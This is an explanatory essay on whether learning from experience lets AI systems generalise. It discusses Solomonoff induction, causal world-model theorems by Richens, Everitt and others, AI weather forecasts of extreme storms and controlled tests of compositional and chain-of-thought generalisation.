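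The full scheme also cannot run on any computer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963. For any prediction program, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next outcome to which the program gives a probability of at most one half. A second program could generate this sequence, but the first will never learn it, so no computable learner can learn every computable pattern. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two of the defenders' replies therefore conflict. They answer the worry about language by appealing to the long run and the worry about computability by appealing to approximations, but no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run.

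Practical systems don't need universality if their biases suit the world, and neural networks seem to favour simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, strongly favoured number sequences with short descriptions, and that even untrained networks with random settings had this tendency. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks of different complexity. When the examples in their input fitted both a simple and a complex hypothesis, the networks consistently chose the simple one. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) offers a partial explanation, namely that the standard practice of keeping a network's numerical settings small acts as a strong preference for short programs.

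This preference can also mislead. The roadside detector that learned to recognise a single texture from a game engine was using a very simple rule.

### The long tail

Levesque gives a different reason for doubting experience in Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017). Some events are so rare that a learner may never meet one, yet large enough to dominate the average. He imagines someone sampling from a trillion numbers to estimate their average. Most of the numbers are tiny, and the first ten average 100. About one in a thousand is around a million, which brings the average to roughly 1,000, where it stays for a million samples. Then a single value of 10 billion adds 10,000 to the average, raising it to about 11,000 (Levesque rounds this to 10,000). It stays there for a billion samples, until a value of 100 trillion adds another 100,000.

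Levesque then treats each number as the deaths in one simulated year of using a new technology, meant to solve a problem that kills 36,000 people a year. After a billion simulations the technology looks much safer than the problem, but one more simulation makes it look about three times as deadly. Collecting more data does not reliably solve this. Only a thousand numbers in the collection, or one in a billion, are 100 trillion, so a random sample of a billion numbers has a 37% chance of missing them all.

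This is a serious problem for a learner that only tallies the outcomes it is trying to predict. But learners can also acquire general principles, and a principle learned in one setting may apply to events that have never happened in another. In Levesque's example, anyone who knows that the world has about 8 billion people can reject the 100 trillion deaths, a difficulty Levesque mentions but sets aside. Capping every value at 8 billion gives a long-run average of about 9,000, well below 36,000, though a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone would still be an excellent reason to refuse the technology. People learned the size of the population by observation, although they could not have learned it from the simulated death counts.

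Russell's work suggests how a learner might acquire such principles. Someone who has visited many countries can learn that all the cars in any one country drive on the same side of the road. In a new country, she needs to see only one car to know which side the others will use. She could not work that out from a tally of how often cars around the world drive on the left. Causal models, which predict the effects of interventions, are another way to apply knowledge of common cases to rare ones.

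A learned principle helps only with rare events that obey it, and the learner has usually tested it on common ones. Hand-written rules have the same limit, because the people who write them have also seen only a finite sample of the world. Rare events therefore give no reason to prefer hand-written rules to a learner.

### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper agreed with Hume that induction cannot be justified, but held that science does not use it. He argued that scientists instead make bold conjectures, deduce predictions from them and try to prove the conjectures wrong. If a prediction fails, deduction alone shows that the conjecture was false. On this view, an unexpected observation is useful because it eliminates a mistaken theory.

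Part of the oatmeal example works as Popper describes. The six bad bowls refute 252 of the 256 rules without any induction. But the remaining four rules contradict one another, none has failed a test, and the eater still has to decide about the seventh bowl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that practical decisions seem to need some way to judge that the evidence supports one unrefuted hypothesis more than another. Popper said that a theory that survives tests is better "corroborated", but treating past survival as a reason to rely on the theory tomorrow is itself induction. Past survival also does not favour green over grue, since both have passed the same tests.

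His advice about testing is still valuable. An engineer who simulates the most extreme conditions she can think of may find Levesque's giant numbers far sooner than one who samples at random. But she will still need induction to decide what to do with the designs that pass.

### Larson's objection

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that coping with novelty requires abduction, which induction cannot supply. The commuter could count rides for years without the idea of roadworks appearing in her tally. Someone has to think of roadworks before evidence can support or undermine the idea.

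One response relies on the blurry line between abduction and induction. The philosopher Leah Henderson, for example, has suggested that inference to the best explanation may be just another way of describing induction. But inference to the best explanation concerns how to choose among explanations, so this response largely misses Larson's complaint, which is about how a machine comes up with them in the first place.

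Bayesians, who assign probabilities to hypotheses and update them on evidence, have a better answer. Solomonoff's collection contains every computable hypothesis from the start. McCarthy complained that nobody gives a probability to a sea monster before thinking of one, but this collection already gives a small probability to every sea monster that a program can describe. Rathmanner and Hutter extend the approach to practical systems that can consider only a few hypotheses at a time. When such a system adds a hypothesis, it gives it the weight 2^(−L), where L is the hypothesis's length, and updates on all the old evidence as if the hypothesis had been there from the beginning. This weighting also penalises hypotheses that merely copy out the observations. Such a hypothesis is at least as long as the shortest description of the observations, so it gets very little weight if they are complicated.

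This explains how far to trust a new hypothesis, but not how to find one. There are about a billion programs of 30 bits and a billion billion of 60 bits. Program induction systems search through spaces like these and find hypotheses that nobody gave them, so machines can do this in principle, but finding a good hypothesis in time is difficult. An essay published by Glass Bead adds that a purely formal measure of simplicity loses the context that makes simplicity useful, involves arbitrary choices, and is limited by computing power.

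Experience of ordinary events can provide context that makes the right explanation of an extraordinary one short enough to find. Rathmanner and Hutter define the complexity of one thing given another as the length of the shortest program that produces the first with the second as input. To use invented figures, a car with no concept of streets or crowds might need 60 bits to express "a parade has closed this road", and the search would be hopeless. A car that has learned about closed roads and parades separately might need only 10, which leaves about a thousand candidates of that length to check. If the explanation needs a concept the car has never learned, the program must also build that concept, and every extra bit doubles the number of candidates.

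## Has it been proved that adapting to change requires a model of causes?

A self-driving car that has causal knowledge of parades and road closures can predict that a parade will block its way, and that closing a road will not cause a parade. It could not make the second prediction just from how often the two occur together. Some researchers have long argued that no system can adapt to changed circumstances without causal knowledge. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this claim, though under narrower conditions than its title suggests. The proof supports the case for causal knowledge much better than the case for induction.

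### Causal models and interventions

The commuter's bus can serve as an example again, with invented figures. There are roadworks near the hospital on 20% of days. The bus skips the hospital stop on 80% of the days with roadworks and on 5% of the others, which comes to 20% of all days. A Bayesian network represents this as a graph with an arrow from roadworks to skipping. Each variable has a probability that depends only on its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it, and the graph has no loops. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of any combination of values:

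P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ given its parents) · … · P(vₙ given its parents)

An arrow in such a network doesn't necessarily mean that one thing causes the other. In this example, there are roadworks on 80% of the days when the bus skips the stop and on 5% of the days when it doesn't, so the figures are the same in both directions. A network with the arrow reversed would fit the commuter's records just as well, and more days of records would not help her choose between the two networks.

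The two networks make different predictions about interventions, which are changes made to a variable from outside. Suppose the bus company orders its drivers to skip the stop every day. The network with the arrow from roadworks to skipping predicts that there will still be roadworks on 20% of days, while the reversed network predicts 80%. A Bayesian network is causal if it correctly predicts the results of interventions when we set the forced variable to its new value, drop that variable's own probability from the product, and leave the other probabilities unchanged.

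### Reading a causal model from an agent's bets

Regret is the expected value an agent loses compared with the best available policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let an agent bet every morning on whether the bus will skip the stop, and win one point if it is right. Before it bets, an observer tells it about any intervention planned for that day. For example, a dispatcher will order the driver to skip the stop with probability q, and otherwise nobody will interfere. If p is the natural chance of skipping, the chance on that day is

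q + (1 − q)·p

An agent with no regret bets on "skip" when q + (1 − q)·p is above one half and on "stop" when it is below. The observer tries different values of q and finds that the bet switches at q = 0.375. At that point 0.375 + 0.625·p = 0.5, so the observer can work out from the bets alone that p, the probability that the bus skips the stop, is 0.2.

The observer can then intervene on the roadworks too. On days when the city has cancelled all roadworks, the agent switches its bet at q = 0.474, which means the chance of skipping is 5%. On days when roadworks are certain, the agent bets on "skip" from the start, so the observer instead tells it that a dispatcher may order the driver to stop. The agent switches when the probability of that order reaches 0.375. Since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the chance of skipping on those days is 80% without the order. Forcing the roadworks changes the chance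 of skipping, so the arrow runs from roadworks to skipping. If r is the natural frequency of roadworks, then 0.8·r + 0.05·(1 − r) = 0.2, which gives r = 0.2 and completes the network.

An agent that relied on the reversed network would put the chance of skipping at 20%, whatever the city did about roadworks. On days when roadworks were certain, the agent would bet on "stop" and lose four times out of five. An agent can avoid losses like this only if its bets reflect the correct direction of the arrow.

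Richens and Everitt proved that the method works far beyond this example. They consider local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. They also allow mixtures, which carry out one of several interventions with given probabilities. An observer who knows the variables, the agent's payoffs and its optimal policy under every mixture can work out the causal graph of everything that influences the payoff, including all its probabilities. The proof works backwards from the direct causes of the payoff to the causes of those causes. It even recovers relations between variables that the agent never observes.

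The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, and the exceptions depend on exact coincidences. For example, one variable might change how widely another varies but never its average, in a task where the payoff depends only on the average.

### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents have some regret. Near the switching point both bets are about equally good, so an agent that may lose up to δ can switch a little early or late. At the moment it switches, the chance of skipping can be anything from (1 − δ)/2 to (1 + δ)/2. The observer's estimate of p can then be wrong by up to

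δ / (2·(1 − q))

If the agent switches at q = 0.375 and its regret is at most 0.05, the natural chance of skipping is between 16% and 24%. If the regret can reach 0.10, the range is 12% to 28%. Doubling the limit on regret therefore doubles the possible error. Richens and Everitt proved that the error also grows linearly in the general case for small δ. Their procedure never adds a false arrow to the graph, but it can miss a cause whose effect is about as small as the regret.

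The converse is also true. Someone with the causal model can work out the best policy after any of these interventions, for any payoff that depends on the same variables. Small errors in the model cause proportionately small regret. This result is less surprising, and researchers already knew it for exact models.

Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no decision. Each simulated agent chose at random between its two options whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. Even when the bound was 30% of the difference in expected value between the options, the procedure found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the simulated agents were built to meet the theorem's assumptions, so the simulation tests the procedure and doesn't show whether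 trained networks behave this way.

### Which surprises the theorem covers

The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment before the payoff, such as betting on the bus or labelling a photograph. It doesn't cover steering a car. The cruise control that held its speed on an unexpected hill is not a counterexample, because its commands change the speed it controls. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases and say that the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

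The theorem also assumes an idealised agent that is told exactly which intervention has occurred, whereas real agents have to find this out through their senses. Richens and Everitt reply that knowing the shift only makes the task easier, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge. This is a fair reply for an agent that already performs well without being told, since it could ignore the information. But the theorem leaves out noticing that something has changed and working out what, which is a large part of coping with the unexpected.

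The theorem's most serious limit is its fixed list of variables. It excludes shifts that add a new variable, so it barely applies to the first patients with an unknown bacterium. Treating the bacterium as a variable whose value had been "absent" until then would bring the case under the theorem, but only by assuming that the doctors already respond well to its arrival, which is the ability in question.

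The agent must also do well under every local intervention on every relevant variable. No real system comes close. A system that copes with some shifts presumably has part of the causal model, as Richens and Everitt expect, but their theorem does not establish which part.

### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do change the world. It concerns an old dispute over whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal representation of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that it does not, because the world is its own best model. Many successful agents since then have been "model-free", meaning that their designers gave them no explicit model and trained them directly to act well.

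In this theorem, the world has a finite number of states, the agent always sees the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from a state s to a state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability. An observer who sees only how the agent acts on different goals can then estimate every P with an error of at most

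√( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )

The proof again relies on an agent that switches between two options. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 20% of the time. The observer gives it a goal it can achieve in two ways: turn left first and then push the door 100 times with at most k openings, or turn right first and then push it 100 times with more than k openings. A perfect robot picks the option more likely to succeed. It turns right when k is small and switches to turning left when k reaches 20, the median number of openings. The observer can divide that value of k by the 100 pushes to estimate that the door opens about 20% of the time.

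For a door like this one, the bound fixes the probability to within 6 percentage points if an agent has δ = 0.1 on goals up to depth 101, and to within 0.6 on goals up to depth 10,001. But for a transition that happens once in a thousand attempts, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the requirement and have learned almost nothing about rare events, which often cause systems to fail. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such agents need not learn low-probability transitions.

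They also proved that an agent needs no model if it cares only about the next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to get it where it wants to go, but not how likely. If all actions were equally good, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so no one could infer the probabilities from the agent's choices.

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a world with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Encouragingly, the method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the random movement, so the experiment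 shows that an observer can extract a model known to be there, not that a model-free agent would form one.

Pursuing new goals also takes less causal knowledge than adapting to a new environment. In the bus example, an agent could plan perfectly if it knew how likely each combination of roadworks and skipping was after each of its actions. It could do this without knowing which of the two causes the other on the same day, unless somebody intervened on one of them.

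### Extensions from 2026

The 2025 theorem assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions for δ below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between turning left and right always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and we can learn nothing about the door from its choices.

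As Cifuentes acknowledges, the extension to agents with limited senses implies that even a robot that cannot perceive anything must know how often the door opens to succeed at these goals. This strange conclusion follows because the goals have no deadline. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually push the door 100 times, so it needs knowledge only for its first turn, when it chooses between "at most k" and "more than k". The result also depends on defining the goals by what really happens. If they concerned only what the robot observes, a blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes adds that penalising slowness might make the theorem false. The result is therefore hard to read as a general fact about coping with poor information.

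Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed a different requirement by asking the agent to do well only on average over a chosen set of tasks, rather than on every task. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. An agent that always bets against it succeeds 20% of the time instead of 80%, losing 75% of the best possible success rate. An agent whose average loss on such bets is 5% can therefore make the wrong bet at most 5/75 of the time, or about 7%. So an agent with a low average loss must still distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

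The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Two patients may have the same temperature now, but one took a fever-reducing drug an hour ago. If opposite bets about tomorrow's temperature are therefore clearly best for the two patients, an agent that has forgotten about the drug must do badly on at least one of them.

Nayebi also proved some negative results. Simple yes-or-no bets reveal which outcome an agent considers more likely, but in general not its probability. An observer can find the probability only by comparing the event with lotteries of many different odds. Even perfect knowledge of what each action leads to does not settle counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who died after one treatment would have survived with another. The theorems show only that an agent must make the distinctions that the chosen tasks test. A good average on those tasks is a more realistic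 requirement than success at everything, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent will handle the unexpected, because an agent with a very good average can still fail badly in a situation that is rare or missing from the test.

### How the agent got its model

These theorems show that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses a model when it acts, as Richens and colleagues note about their own result. An engineer who knows the true network for the bus could work out the best bet for many interventions in advance and store the answers in a table. An observer could recover the network from those answers, even though an agent using the table would only be looking them up.

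The table also shows why the theorems don't prove that induction is necessary. Richens and Everitt write that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model, but their proof assumes nothing about where the agent's policies came from. The agent may have inferred the model from observations, or a designer may have built it in.

An agent that can learn after the change may not have needed the causal model beforehand. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who adapts to a changed group of patients by trying treatments at random and seeing which ones help. Once the doctor has done this for every kind of change, an observer can reconstruct the causal graph from all the resulting policies. But the doctor found each policy from the results in one group and never had to know how the diseases affect each other. Trial and error leads to losses, and if these count towards the regret, the doctor may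 exceed the bound. The theorem therefore supports the need for a causal model most strongly when an agent has to get things right after a change before it can experiment.

In that situation, induction from ordinary records may not be enough. The commuter's records fit either causal direction, but the right bets depend on which direction is correct once the city starts to schedule or cancel roadworks. No training method could guarantee good bets from those records alone, however many years they covered. The agent would also need the results of some interventions, or an assumption from its designer about the causal direction.

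## How far do trained networks generalise in controlled tests?

The theorems about causal models apply to agents that already do well after a change. Researchers can check whether trained networks do this by withholding something from training and then testing the networks on it. Weather forecasting suits such tests well because the training data are public and every storm has a measured strength.

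### Cyclones stronger than any in training

FourCastNet is a neural network that takes a description of the global atmosphere and predicts what it will look like six hours later. It makes longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in. It is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet on several versions of the data for 1979 to 2015. From one version they removed every sample in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5.

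Removing the strong cyclones also removed a quarter of the data, which might have harmed the network by itself. As a control, the researchers removed a quarter of the samples at random from another version of the data but kept the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

One of these was Hurricane Lee, which strengthened very quickly in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control networks fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones all predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The results for all 20 storms were similar. Even when the researchers started the forecast after a storm had passed the 988 hPa threshold, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards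 the strengths in their training data.

Nothing in the forecasts revealed this failure. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the storms' paths, weak cyclones and global weather about as well as the others did.

The reduced training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, so unfamiliar pressure values alone do not explain the failure. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour. The relations between pressure, wind and the other variables therefore differ, and training on storms outside the tropics did not help the network predict tropical cyclones.

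Training on strong storms from another ocean did help. The researchers trained further networks on data that lacked strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. These networks predicted that unseen Category 5 storms in the ocean without strong training examples would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on the full data. This result was not guaranteed, because FourCastNet's inputs implicitly reveal location, so it could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

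A network can apparently forecast a strong storm fairly well without reproducing one of the basic physical relations that govern it. Near the centre of a cyclone, the wind should roughly balance the pressure differences, and in ERA5 it does. The networks' forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data had included strong cyclones.

### Rain in Dubai

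In April 2024 the area around Dubai had 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The highest total for the area in the training data of three leading AI weather models was 33 millimetres. Yet two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, distinguish two ways a network could make such a forecast. It could extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai to a stronger one, or it could use what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. The training data contained many storms of the same type with at least as much rain, all between 20 and 50 degrees north. The researchers found signs of translocation and no evidence of extrapolation. This evidence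 is weaker than that from the cyclone experiment, because they did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS without those other storms, which would have been too expensive. They instead trained the models further on altered data and traced which parts of the map influenced the forecast for Dubai.

### Do AI models fail on record-breaking weather?

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at some place broke the record for that calendar month in the training data. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting neighbouring places in the same heatwave separately. The AI models mostly beat the leading physics-based model on ordinary weather but lost to it on records at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion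 to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling. The physics-based model has no such ceiling because its equations apply to weather of any strength.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that the comparison was unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast and are trained to minimise its squared error. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 36 or 42 degrees, with equal probability, and the record is 40. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 39, so even a perfect forecaster trained this way would not predict a record, despite the 50% chance of one. The physics-based model produces one possible course of the weather, which can include a record.

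Wessel and colleagues instead compared systems that estimate probabilities by producing many forecasts, using heat over land in 2022. They scored each system by the squared difference between the probability it gave to a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if the record occurred and 0 if it did not. Three days ahead, the two AI systems did 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the observed records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI systems. A routine statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, so that gap mostly reflects physics-based forecasts that were too similar to one another. The correction did not close the gap in the probability scores.

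This reply seems right about the comparison, and it removes much of the evidence that AI models are generally worse at extremes. It does not affect the withheld-cyclone experiment, where the networks differed only in their training data. Success on records also does not show that a network can extrapolate, because both record studies define a record separately for each place and month. A temperature that breaks the January record in one city may be ordinary there in June or somewhere else in January, so a network could forecast many of these records by translocation.

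Current AI models also forecast cyclones well when their training data includes strong ones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), the best model located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble did, but it still underestimated peak winds. The training data for WeatherNext Cyclones also includes a database of historical cyclones. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, its forecasts of path, strength and size are as accurate as those that leading operational models make a day or more later.

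One experiment suggests the opposite. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a model that takes the first hours of a storm over southeast Texas and generates possible continuations. They withheld the 96 most extreme storm sequences from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak intensity. This share did not fall systematically as storms became more severe.

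This is encouraging, but StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet. The researchers specified that StormGen should generate an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme. They also chose the withheld storms for their combination of duration and intensity, so the training data may have included some storms that lasted as long and others that were as intense.

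### New combinations of known parts

Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can combine familiar parts in new ways. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks lack the ability that lets anyone who understands "run", "jump" and "run twice" understand "jump twice" as well. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network has to translate into actions. When they picked the test commands at random, the best network got 99.8% right. When the test commands needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was 20.8%. When the network had seen "jump" only by itself in training and had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", the best score was 1.2%.

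A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had suggested that networks might do better if they were trained on many tasks governed by similar rules. Their *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) tried this with a constantly changing stream of tasks that required combining parts, and concluded that networks trained this way can be as systematic as people. The debate then moved to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which language models write out their reasoning one step at a time.

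### Does step-by-step reasoning break down?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters. The puzzles used two operations: moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and moving the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem named two operations to apply in order, and the model wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

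A model got everything right on the combinations it had trained on. The researchers then trained it on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested it on the fourth, such as moving the first letter to the end twice. It wrote a completely correct solution in 0.01% of cases. It always got the intermediate string right and made its error in the second step.

The paper describes this as copying patterns from the training data, and the design of the experiment suggests why. A model trained on every pair except "move, move" has only seen a move followed by the alphabet shift. The rule "after a move, shift the alphabet" therefore fits the training data just as well as the rule "do what the second instruction says", and the model's inductive bias happened to favour the wrong one. A person would probably have guessed correctly, but mainly because people know from other experience that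 instructions are meant to be followed.

In another test, the researchers trained a model on the two operations in one order only and tested it on the reverse order. It got every final answer right but every intermediate string wrong. Both orders give the same result, so the model could keep using the order it had learned and still reach the right answer. Marking only the final answers would have made this look like perfect generalisation.

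Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to make four. Changing the format of the problem by inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol lowered accuracy, mostly when the change affected the string or the names of the operations.

The models generally learned the new combination quickly once about 15 in every 100,000 examples in a further round of training were of the missing kind. If the wrong rule and the right one fit the original data equally well, a few examples that contradict the wrong rule should be enough for a model to learn the right one.

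Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem, which in simplified form is

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B·Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

Here B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how different the training and test distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If none of the test problems could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side of the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. Every learner satisfies this bound, including one that makes no mistakes. The theorem therefore allows for failure on new combinations but gives no reason to expect it.

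### When composition works

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, proved a more useful bound for a network that has learned single steps and must combine them into an unfamiliar chain. Let r₁ be the network's expected loss on the first step, r₂ its expected loss on the second when it starts from a correct intermediate state, and so on up to step T. If the network writes k word fragments per step, then

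final loss ≤ C·k·(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where C does not depend on the number of steps. The idea behind the proof is simple. If the final answer is wrong, some step must have been the first to go wrong, and at that step the network was still working from a correct state. The chance of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the chances of an error at each step. With an error rate of 1% per step, a chain of seven steps fails at most 7% of the time, even if the network has never seen that chain.

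The network also has to learn the steps from a limited number of examples. Liang and colleagues showed that the error this causes grows with √(T/n), where T is the length of the chain and n is the number of examples for each step. Making the chain four times as long doubles this error. It would quadruple if each step were learned separately, but one network learns all the steps and can use the examples for each to get better at the others.

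They tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, using five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. Each version of the model received about 5,000 steps of training. These are its scores on new problems:

| Training problems | Steps written out? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
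| Three steps | Yes | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| One step | No | 11% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Three steps | No | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

Writing out the steps greatly improved the model's results, including on problems with operations it had practised only on their own. When Liang and colleagues kept "reverse" out of all the longer training problems, the model solved 87% of the nine-step problems if it wrote out the steps and 6% if it had to answer directly.

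The result in the first row is worse than the theorem might suggest. A score of 92% on three-step problems implies an error rate of about 2.8% per step. At that rate the model would have solved 77% of the nine-step problems, but it solved only 22%. Individual steps must have become less reliable in longer chains, probably because the model had practised each operation with nothing left to do afterwards, whereas the first step of a nine-step problem comes with a list of eight more. In the theorem's terms, the steps no longer came from the training distribution, and Liang and colleagues prove that each such difference adds to the possible error.

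This also helps reconcile the two studies. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the model had never moved a letter in the second step after moving one in the first, so the step was new to it as well as the combination. In the later experiment, the model's written steps normally repeated the current string and the list of remaining operations, so it could treat every step in much the same way. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems but by only about one percentage point on three-step problems, presumably because there was less to keep track of.

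### Obscure programming languages

Both of those studies used artificial puzzles. *EsoLang-Bench* tests large commercial models on 80 ordinary programming problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In each obscure language they received the full documentation, and in some runs also worked examples or up to five rounds of feedback from running their code. The table gives the best result of any model in any run, along with the number of public code collections labelled with the language on the website GitHub:

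| Language | Collections on GitHub | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 80 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2 |

The models did far better in Python than in the other languages. Scarce training data is probably part of the reason, but it does not explain how results varied among the obscure languages. The models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has far more public examples, and they solved nothing in Whitespace, which also has more examples than Befunge-98. Some of the gap must therefore come from how awkward the languages are. Whitespace programs, for example, consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks.

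Three worked examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. *EsoLang-Bench* contrasts this with earlier work on Pyth, a terse language derived from Python, where examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples seem to help more when a model can connect the new language to one it has learned.

The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their makers have since replaced several times. The scores are therefore evidence about one generation of models, tested without the ability to use tools such as a translator they had written in Python.

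### Do ordinary scores predict performance under shift?

Buyers of an AI system usually have only its score on an ordinary test, which is often a reasonable guide to how it will do in other conditions. Image classifiers that do better on ordinary test pictures commonly do better on shifted ones too, though all lose accuracy on the shifted ones. This makes sense when the shifted pictures still show the same objects and mostly call for the same skills. Language models can also improve on both familiar and shifted tests together. In *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that a training method based on abstract solution strategies raised scores by 2.1 points on mathematics problems from the training sources and by 3.9 points on problems from other sources.

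But the relationship doesn't hold in several of the experiments above. The FourCastNet networks had nearly equal ordinary scores but very different results on Category 5 storms. On record-breaking weather, the ranking of the single-forecast AI models and the physics-based model reversed. Chalumeau and colleagues found that an overall score can be misleading even when it covers only the area around cyclones. GenCast scored better than FourCastNet 3 in that area, but for about the first six days FourCastNet 3 was closer on average to the correct peak winds.

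Part of the reason is that cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the points on a global map. If a model's errors start out the same size everywhere and double inside cyclones, its average error rises by only 0.5%, which is easy to overlook or to offset with a tiny improvement elsewhere. The other part is that training can leave two networks with equally good rules for common cases but different rules for rare ones. An ordinary test cannot distinguish them, just as three points cannot distinguish two curves that pass through all three.

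### Combinations, ranges and rules

Controlled tests can present a network with new combinations of known parts, values beyond the observed range, or new rules. Networks have done best with new combinations and worst with values beyond the range, at least when the training data contained no similar case that could stand in for the missing one.

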